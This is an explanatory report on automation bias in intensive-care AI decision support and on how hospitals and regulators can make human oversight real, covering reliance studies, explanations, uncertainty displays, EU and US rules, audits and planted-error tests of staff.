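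*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* tested the opposite kind of change, presenting an AI as socially understanding. The AI always recommended the answer the participant had not chosen, so its advice was right only when the participant had been wrong. This presentation raised the share of wrong answers that participants corrected after the advice (RAIR) from 0.26 to 0.39, but lowered the share of right answers that they kept (RSR) from 0.76 to 0.68. Participants had been right at first in 64 per cent of decisions, and at these rates they would end up right in about 58 per cent with or without the change. They followed the AI's advice more often when it was presented as socially understanding, but were no better at telling when to follow it.

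An alert can flag a problem instead of giving an instruction without taking more of the doctor's time. For example, a sepsis alert could show that the patient's blood pressure is falling and her lactate has doubled, instead of telling the doctor to start treatment. *Owning Decisions* argues that descriptive systems leave more of the value judgement to people than recommendations do, but can still favour certain goals and values. A flag for "poor outcome" on the sixth day depends on someone's view of which outcomes are poor. A flag also becomes an instruction if hospital rules require staff to act on it, as they did for the nurse in California.

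### Evidence instead of a verdict

Doctors choosing a treatment for sepsis may need something between an alert and a recommended dose. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) broke the software's output into "reasoning cues", small pieces of information such as an unusual feature of the case, the patient's risk of dying, or how often doctors gave similar patients a certain drug.

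The team trained a model on the records of about 15,000 intensive care patients with suspected sepsis. For each new patient, it finds the 100 most similar patients and counts their outcomes. A doctor considering diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) can select them on the screen and see how many of the 100 received them and how those patients did. These counts are easier to understand than the value the AI Clinician assigns to a pair of doses, but they have the same weakness, because the records may leave out important differences between patients.

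The researchers observed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud about four difficult cases based on real patients. Each doctor had AI support for three of the cases, with a different screen each time.

Simply mentioning a treatment influenced the doctors. For a man who probably had too much fluid in his body, 12 of the 19 doctors whose screen mentioned diuretics considered giving them, and nine gave them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. Seeing what other doctors had done could also make participants doubt themselves. One wanted to stop fluids and give diuretics, saw that "pretty much nobody did that", and looked for another plan.

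Other cues led doctors to examine the evidence more closely. One screen flagged a woman's history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to give her less fluid, but her latest heart scan showed no such disease. Four of the five doctors who saw this flag looked for further signs and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre. The flag made doctors more willing to give fluid because it prompted them to recheck her record.

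Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether these decisions were better or how long the cues took to use. The study shows how evidence can enter a doctor's reasoning, and that a system can influence doctors even without recommending a treatment. For example, a designer who lists three treatments and leaves out a fourth has already influenced the decision. Participants also wanted the description of unusual features only after they had formed their own impression, so these cues would work best if doctors made their own decision first.

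### Why explanations often fail

Explaining a recommendation may do little to help doctors judge it. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, explanatory heatmaps barely helped clinicians who were given advice from a biased model, and Nagendran and colleagues found that explanations made no substantial difference to prescriptions for sepsis.

An explanation helps a doctor to catch errors only if it tends to look worse when the advice is wrong. Suppose an algorithm is right 80 per cent of the time, so the odds that its advice is right are 4 to 1. If its explanation looks convincing for 90 per cent of right answers and 80 per cent of wrong ones, a convincing explanation changes the odds to

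4 × 0.90/0.80 = 4.5

which means a probability of 82 per cent instead of 80. The doctor has read an explanation and learned almost nothing. If only 20 per cent of wrong answers came with a convincing explanation, the odds would be 18 to 1, or 95 per cent.

Many explanations are uninformative because they describe the model instead of the patient. If the line carrying the vasopressor has come loose, the software might display low blood pressure as the reason for recommending a higher dose. That reason is accurate but doesn't alert the doctor to the loose line. A chatbot's fluent argument can be just as unhelpful.

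Readers also differ in how well they can judge an argument. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises experiments by Xu and colleagues in which laypeople and primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions with various kinds of explanation. Laypeople showed more automation bias, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

Explanations work better when they contain something a doctor can check. One of Everett's participants noticed that the AI had described a patient as having a fever, although the case listed a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), and its reply acknowledged the mistake. In Qazi's trial, the chatbot supported one wrong diagnosis with a test result that the doctors had never received. Software could link each claim to the supporting entry in the patient's record, so that a missing entry would be obvious.

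The content of an explanation may also matter more than its type. Sivaraman and colleagues compare two earlier studies. In one, similar past examples helped people more than a list of influential features, and in the other, features helped more. The examples that helped also showed whether the AI had been right about them, and the features that helped pointed to a specific area of a chest X-ray, so both gave people something they could use to judge the AI's answer.

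### Showing uncertainty or withholding advice

An algorithm that can estimate its own uncertainty could display it or give no advice in doubtful cases. Suppose software rates its advice as reliable for 80 patients in 100 and is correct for 72 of them, but is correct for only 12 of the other 20. Doctors deciding alone are correct for 75 per cent of patients in both groups. If they always follow the software, they make 84 correct decisions, but if it withholds advice on the doubtful 20, they make 87, because they decide correctly for 15 of those patients instead of 12.

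Withholding low-confidence advice helps only if the software is more accurate when it is more confident. If it were equally accurate for all 100 patients, withholding advice about 20 of them would lower the number of right decisions from 84 to about 82. Doctors most need a warning about patients unlike those in the training data, but such software is often most confidently wrong about these patients.

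No trial seems to have tested whether either measure helps intensivists reject wrong advice and keep right advice. Sivaraman and colleagues describe research on uncertainty estimates in simpler tasks, but say that such aids often have inconsistent effects on reliance. Their own study provides the closest evidence from intensive care. When the screen showed that a patient was as likely as not to need vasopressors, one doctor decided to give a small, rapid dose of fluid and see how she responded. The uncertainty prompted a further test, as it should, but this was only one doctor with a hypothetical patient.

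Doctors liked it less when the software withheld advice. It made no recommendation about a treatment that fewer than ten of the 100 similar patients had received. The rule is sensible because if three of ten patients died, the true death rate could be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. But it often left doctors without an answer about the treatments that interested them most. One doctor thought the screen could have been the most useful of all, but "it just never really provided an answer".

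Clinicians can also misread a lack of advice. If a sepsis alert doesn't appear, a nurse may assume that the patient's risk is low when the software had too little data to estimate it. A message such as "too few similar patients" would prevent this and take a second to read.

### Minutes or a day

Everett's time figures come from written cases with a chatbot, and other evidence is just as limited. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined three studies and found that working with a language model took 0.4 minutes longer on average, but the true difference could be anything from about four minutes less to five minutes more.

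Having doctors decide before they see the advice makes little sense for the sepsis alert on the first night, because the alert is meant to point out something they may not have noticed. Hiding it until the doctor had written an assessment could delay antibiotics. One clinician told Sivaraman and colleagues that delay at this stage is probably much more harmful than treating too heavily, and several said that their first steps largely follow a protocol. A descriptive flag suits this decision if it names the measurements behind it, so that the nurse can check them at once.

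At three in the morning, the specialist choosing a vasopressor dose has a few minutes and usually some idea of what it should be. The specialist could state a dose and the nurse could enter it before the software shows its own. This would take seconds. A large gap between the two doses would be a reason to check the line and the monitor, or to call a colleague. The screen should show little besides the two doses, because doctors in a hurry are unlikely to study charts, and the pathology experts relied more on the AI when they had only ten seconds.

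Reasoning cues suit the decisions on a morning round, such as whether to remove fluid or reduce several treatments at once. Clinicians described these as judgement calls on which colleagues differ, and taking a few extra minutes to decide rarely harms the patient.

Doctors deciding whether to continue life-sustaining treatment usually have time to form separate judgments and compare them. Two intensivists and the nurse could each write down a prognosis and their reasons without consulting one another, and the software could make its estimate from the record alone. The three clinicians could then compare the results, look up facts they disagree on, and wait a day before speaking to the patient's daughter about stopping. If the unit uses a system like the one from Amsterdam, it should hide the percentage of intensivists who would continue treatment until all three have written down their own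 views.

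## How hospitals and regulators can make human oversight real

Nurses need time to read an algorithm's recommendation and permission to disagree with it, and hospitals control both. Without them, even a well-designed screen is of little use. Most rules on medical AI already require a human to oversee it, but few explain what that person must be able to do.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners worried that a soldier who only approved targets on a screen would not really control an attack. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) turned the phrase into a theory with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Tracing means at least one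 of those people understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

A ventilator that adjusts itself every few seconds can meet both conditions without anyone approving each change, if it does what clinicians want and an intensivist understands how it can fail. A doctor who approves every dose may still lack control. Suppose the woman with septic shock reaches her sixth day, and her daughter explains that her mother would refuse to live in a nursing home. Software that still aims only for survival no longer tracks the reasons that should govern her treatment, whoever signs the prescription. Tracing fails if the doctor cannot tell when the software is unreliable and nobody at the hospital or the developer has taken responsibility for finding out.

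Omeljančiuk and colleagues propose five requirements for medicine: clinical judgement comes first, nobody forces clinicians to automate, the AI's output is traceable and explainable, patients know about its use, and clinicians keep their authority. A ward manager would struggle to establish whether clinical judgement comes first, but could more easily ask whether staff have the information, time, skill and authority to override the software without being punished.

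| Condition | How a ward could check it |
|---|---|
| Information | Ask staff which data the software uses and for which patients it often fails |
| Time | Compare how long staff take to accept advice with how long a proper check takes |
| Skill | Give staff simulated cases, some without the software and some with wrong advice |
| Authority | Ask the most junior nurse on a night shift to override the software in a drill, and count the approvals needed |
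| No penalty | Compare the explanations and reviews that follow an override with those that follow an acceptance |

Time is the easiest condition to measure and probably the easiest to neglect. A nurse who receives 30 alerts in a shift needs two hours to check them at four minutes each. In an extreme case from health insurance, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of how the system worked. But nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so a doctor's approval at that speed could not add anything to the software's answer.

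The last condition protects reasonable overrides, even those that prove wrong. A nurse who stops a sepsis protocol because leukaemia explains the abnormal blood count has acted reasonably, even if the patient is later found to have sepsis as well. If a hospital protects only overrides that turn out well, staff will still be safer agreeing with the software.

### The person who takes the blame

Putting a human in charge can protect the technology more than the patient. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this human a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

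A self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, although federal investigators criticised the company's safety culture and its supervision of drivers. The driver was at fault, but her job was to watch a machine that rarely needed intervention and to react within seconds when it did. A night nurse responsible for a reliable alert system has a similar job.

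Ben Green (2022), a researcher on algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms, because a human seems to be there to catch the errors. A critic quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people treat oversight as a cure-all. Green wanted institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

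The intensivists in the simulation at Imperial stopped 83 per cent of the dangerous recommendations, so removing them from the decision would have been a mistake. A human also has to explain the decision to the family, however accurate the software is. But neither point justifies a rule that merely requires a human to be present. The same doctors let 17 per cent through in a setting that encouraged them to look for danger, and a hospital that has never measured the share its own doctors let through has no basis for assuming it is lower.

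Another approach is to match clinicians' responsibility to their control over the AI. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, surveyed 19 data scientists and interviewed 61 intensive care doctors and nurses about six tasks. They concluded that clinicians should be fully accountable only if they can interpret, predict and control the AI. If clinicians cannot, and the AI is less reliable than a human, the hospital should either not use it or move accountability away from the clinicians. If the AI is at least as reliable as a human, the researchers suggest considering full automation.

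That is more honest than asking someone to supervise a system they cannot understand, but it depends on knowing how reliable the system is. The data scientists favoured fully automating the monitoring of patients' data, and one of them said that if the system sometimes failed, "it's not that patients will die from this". An intensivist would disagree, because an unnoticed fall in blood pressure can kill within minutes. A hospital cannot rewrite malpractice law, but it can use its own incident reviews to examine who chose the software, who set its thresholds and how many staff were on duty, as well as what the nurse clicked.

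### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed rules on oversight. According to the text on activeMind.legal, Article 14 requires companies that make "high-risk" systems to enable overseers to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

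These articles cover information, skill and authority fairly well. They cover time only if it counts as part of "support". Neither article mentions protection for clinicians who override the software or requires hospitals to measure how often their staff accept wrong advice. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own, since wrong advice still affected the trained doctors in Qazi's study.

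Hospitals do not have to comply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed both articles.

| Type of high-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use by those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
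| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without such a change |

Most decision support in intensive care belongs in the second row, because EU law generally treats software that informs treatment as a medical device and requires an outside body to assess it. The third row leaves a large gap, because a private hospital could install a dosing system in July 2028 and use it for years without these duties applying, as long as the developer never changed the design significantly.

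The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, and now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. Article 26 still specifically requires training for overseers.

One reason for the delay is a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the others. Developers who follow such standards can presume they comply with the law, so until the rest are published, they have to work out for themselves what adequate oversight means.

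Most of these rules may not end up applying to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving devices to a part of the Act that would apply to them only to a limited extent, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Manufacturers wanted a single set of rules under device law and were disappointed when the 2026 amendments kept medical devices under the high-risk requirements, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026). The proposal was still under discussion at the end of September, when Germany's association of technical inspection companies warned against it in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). If the proposal is adopted, the dates in the table may matter little to intensive care unless similar duties are added to device law.

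### What US rules require

The US has no equivalent of Article 26. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software, not how doctors use it. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One criterion is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

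The FDA's guidance applies this criterion strictly to urgent decisions, because a clinician who must act at once has no time for an independent review. An alarm that detects sepsis is therefore a medical device in the FDA's view, while software that matches a stable patient to a published guideline may not be. The agency kept its position on urgent decisions when it revised the guidance in January 2026, but it became more lenient in some other respects. For example, it no longer intends to enforce device rules merely because software offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate.

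The FDA is right to treat time as part of oversight. But the exemption depends on whether clinicians could review the advice, so software that displays all its evidence can qualify even if a doctor accepts its advice in two seconds without reviewing it. The guidance is also not legally binding, and it gives nurses no right to override the software.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance for them in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance recommends a formal governance structure, local validation, continued monitoring, training, and confidential reporting of safety problems. Following it would tell a hospital much of what it needs to know about its software. But hospitals do not lose accreditation for ignoring voluntary guidance, and confidential reporting helps more after something has gone wrong than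 when a nurse is in the middle of a disagreement.

Nurses have some protection under older laws that do not mention AI. In Texas, a nurse who believes in good faith that an assignment would breach her duty to a patient can invoke "safe harbor". She must do so when she receives the assignment, and a committee of nurses then reviews it. Her employer may not retaliate, and the state nursing board may not discipline her for the conduct under review. A nurse told to follow a sepsis protocol she considered dangerous could plausibly use this law, though the process would be cumbersome when responding to an alert in the middle of the night.

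Newer laws on AI often address insurers rather than hospitals. Since January 2025, California has required insurers to have a doctor or another qualified professional, not an algorithm alone, make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. This rule does not help a nurse whose hospital requires her to follow an alert.

Unions have begun to bargain over AI. The contracts that ended a strike by nearly 15,000 New York City nurses in February 2026 included safeguards on its use, according to their union. Such a clause is most useful if it states who may override which software and rules out discipline for a reasonable override. A hospital would give up little by agreeing to this, since it could still discipline a nurse who ignored an alert without looking at the patient.

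### What intensive care bodies recommend

Professional bodies in intensive care agree on the need for training and oversight but differ on how cautious to be. The UK's Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine (FICM, 2025) is the most restrictive. It tells departments to appraise the evidence, consider solutions that don't use AI, and make sure they have enough local expertise to audit a model in use. It accepts language models for medical purposes only as part of an authorised medical device or in ethically approved research.

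Cecconi and colleagues (2025), a group of 22 experts, are more concerned with how to bring AI into intensive care successfully. They recommend hospital AI committees, review boards that include patients and ethicists, and AI training from medical school onwards. They also want doctors to learn to judge an uncertain output by whether it is plausible and fits known biology, instead of expecting a full explanation. Omeljančiuk's group, by contrast, requires explainability. Cecconi's group seems closer to the evidence, since explanations have done little to help doctors reject wrong advice.

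Montomoli and colleagues (2024) propose the largest organisational change, which is to create clinical AI departments that would lead the development of AI in hospitals. A large teaching hospital could perhaps afford one, but a small unit would need to share expertise with others or buy fewer systems.

None of these documents provides strong evidence that its advice works. Cecconi and colleagues reached their conclusions through discussion, without grading the evidence or voting.

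| Recommendation | Supported by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Check software on local patients | FICM | Has exposed poor performance, but effect on patients unproven |
| Keep auditing software in use | FICM, Montomoli and colleagues | Has revealed failures, but no known trial |
| Create an AI committee or department | Cecconi and colleagues, Montomoli and colleagues | No known trial |
| Train staff in AI | FICM, Cecconi and colleagues | Wrong advice still affected trained doctors |
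| Restrict language models to authorised devices and research | FICM | No known trial |

FICM's restriction on language models is sensible in principle but hard to enforce. A doctor can consult a chatbot on a private phone, and the hospital can neither audit the advice nor prevent the doctor from seeking it. A unit that bans chatbots without offering an approved one may know less about what its doctors are using.

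### Checking the software and the people

Before a hospital can judge its staff's overrides, it has to know how well the software works on its own patients. FICM notes that published results may not carry over, because diseases, populations and medical practice differ between places. Montomoli and colleagues give the example of a kidney injury algorithm trained mainly on patients whose kidneys received too little blood. It may fail for patients with damage inside the kidney. The developer of the Epic Sepsis Model had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues (2021) measured 0.63 in Michigan.

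The safest way to test the software locally is to run it on live data for some months without showing clinicians its output, so it can't influence treatment or make its own predictions come true. With data from 100 patients who turn out to have sepsis, a hospital can estimate the percentage of cases an alert would catch, to within about ten percentage points either way. A small unit may need a year or more to see that many cases, which is another reason to share the work.

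Once the software is in use, hospitals tend to review overrides, because the software records them and they look like deviations. This can miss most of the harm. Suppose staff follow an alert 300 times in a month and override it 100 times. Reviewers examine 50 cases of each kind and find that staff were wrong in ten of the overrides (20 per cent) and five of the acceptances (10 per cent). At these rates, the whole month would include about 20 wrong overrides and 30 wrong acceptances. A hospital that reviewed only the overrides would miss the larger group and teach staff that disagreeing with the software attracts attention.

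An audit should also include some patients for whom no alert appeared, since automation bias includes missing problems the software did not flag. Reviewers should first see only the information available at the time, without the software's advice or the patient's outcome, and decide what they would have done. Outcomes can then show where the reviewers may have been wrong. Outcomes alone are misleading because doctors may override advice more often for unusual or very sick patients, who would do worse anyway. Outcomes are least informative when treatment was withdrawn, because nearly every patient then dies.

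If doctors record their own decision before they see the advice, the audit can also calculate RAIR and RSR. No trial seems to have tested whether such audits improve care in intensive care units.

### Tests with planted errors

An audit depends on the software making enough mistakes to study. A hospital can learn faster by deliberately adding mistakes, as Festor and colleagues did in their simulation. Airports have done this for decades with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and immediately shows screeners any they miss.

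A hospital should not show a false dose for a real patient, because a busy doctor might give it before anyone could intervene. It can use a simulator instead, or replay old cases on the normal software with the patients' names removed.

Suppose a unit wants to show that its staff would accept fewer than 10 per cent of such errors. If the true rate were 10 per cent, staff would reject each error with a probability of 0.9, and the chance that they would reject all of *n* errors is 0.9ⁿ. For 29 errors this is

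0.9²⁹ = 0.047

or just under 5 per cent. If staff reject all 29, the unit can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 10 per cent. With 28 errors the chance is 0.052, which is slightly too high. To show that the rate is below 5 per cent, the unit would need 59 errors without a single acceptance.

The test is demanding. A unit that lets staff accept one planted error needs to plant 46 for the same level of confidence, but good staff are then more likely to pass.

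| True share of errors that staff accept | Chance of passing: 29 errors, none accepted | Chance of passing: 46 errors, at most one accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 92% |
| 5% | 23% | 32% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 17% (as at Imperial) | under 1% | under 1% |

Even a unit whose staff accept only 5 per cent of errors will probably fail either version. A unit that fails may therefore have good enough oversight but not yet have shown it. The number of errors accepted is still useful because it distinguishes a unit that accepts one in 29 from one that accepts ten.

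The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If one consultant sees all 29, the result describes that consultant and not the unit, so it is better to spread the errors among 29 doctors and nurses from different shifts. The errors should resemble ones the software has made, since a tenfold overdose is too easy to spot. The test should also include sound advice, because somebody who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

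Staff may also catch errors more reliably in a test than at work. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search images for tools, and found that they missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. If an algorithm is wrong once in 100 cases and a test contains an error in every fourth case, the test will probably exaggerate how well staff catch errors. Spreading a few planted errors over months of routine simulation would give a more realistic figure, but it takes many more cases. With one error in every 20 cases, staff would have to work through 580 cases to encounter 29 errors.

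### Loss of skill

A clinician who always works with an algorithm may slowly lose the ability to check it. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) argues that as AI takes over routine bone marrow samples, pathologists will see fewer of the cells they need to know to recognise its mistakes. The hospital would still have a human in the loop, but that person's ability to check the AI would decline every year.

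The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. The doctors were experienced, so the drop did not come from poor training. But the study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, and the patients or the workload may also have changed.

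Relying on automation may weaken thinking more than manual skill. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft by hand had lasted fairly well, but many struggled to keep track of their position and to recognise failed instruments without help. Similarly, an intensive care nurse might still be able to adjust an infusion but be slower to notice an implausible blood pressure reading. Nobody seems to have measured such a loss among intensive care staff who use decision support.

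To keep staff in practice, units could have them make some decisions without the software. If the software reduces wrong decisions from 30 to 20 in every 100, switching it off for one decision in 20 would cause about one extra wrong decision in every 200. Simulated cases avoid these extra errors, and a unit that already runs tests with planted errors could include cases without any advice. Senior doctors risk losing the skill of deciding without software, but junior doctors need the practice most because they may never acquire that skill.

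### Second opinions and ethics consultation

A second doctor can catch an error that the first has accepted. If each lets through 17 per cent of dangerous recommendations, and their mistakes are independent, both would let through about 3 per cent (0.17²). Their mistakes can be independent only if the second doctor decides before hearing the first one's answer or seeing the software's.

Consulting a colleague about every dose would be impractical, so a unit needs a rule for when doctors should ask for a second opinion. A natural rule is to ask when the doctor and the software disagree. Omeljančiuk and colleagues point out that an AI's second opinion does not relieve the doctor of judgement, especially when the two differ. But a rule based only on disagreement misses cases in which the doctor and the software agree and are both wrong. For irreversible decisions, such as withdrawing life-sustaining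 treatment, a second intensivist should give an opinion even when everyone agrees. No trial seems to have tested either rule with AI advice.

Many hospitals have an ethics consultation service that can help with disagreements about values, which another prognosis will not settle. Trained staff meet the doctors and family to clarify what they disagree about. The evidence for this measure is unusually good. Schneiderman and colleagues (2003) studied 551 intensive care patients in seven US hospitals whose treatment involved conflicts over values, randomly assigning them to be offered a consultation or to receive usual care. Mortality did not differ between the groups. Among patients who died in hospital, those offered a consultation had spent about three fewer days there and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. Most of the doctors, nurses and surrogates who took part found the consultations helpful.

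The trial took place long before hospitals had today's algorithms, so it does not show that an ethicist can correct undue deference to them. But the woman's daughter might benefit from an ethicist who asks why a predicted risk of 94 per cent should decide the matter. The ethicist would need to know how the developers trained the model, and few ethics services have that expertise now.

### Who may switch a tool off

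If software is failing for everyone, overriding its advice for one patient does not help the next. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because the pandemic had changed its patient population so much that the model was producing too many false alarms. The hospital's committee for clinical AI made that decision (Finlayson et al., 2021). It could do so because clinicians had noticed the problem and the committee had the authority to act on it.

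If a hospital finds that a high-risk system may endanger health, the AI Act will require it to suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. A committee that meets once a month cannot do this overnight, so the senior doctor or nurse on duty should be able to suspend a tool for the whole unit until the next day without the vendor's permission. The committee should then decide whether to restore it.

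Suspending a tool also has risks. Switching off an unreliable alert for one night usually does little harm if nurses still examine their patients, but if a self-adjusting ventilator's automation is switched off, someone must take over the settings immediately. Each tool needs a written fallback and enough staff to carry it out. A hospital can test this with a drill in which it tells the nurse in charge of a night shift that the dosing software has started giving dangerous advice, then measures how long it takes for the advice to disappear from every screen and for staff to set doses without it.
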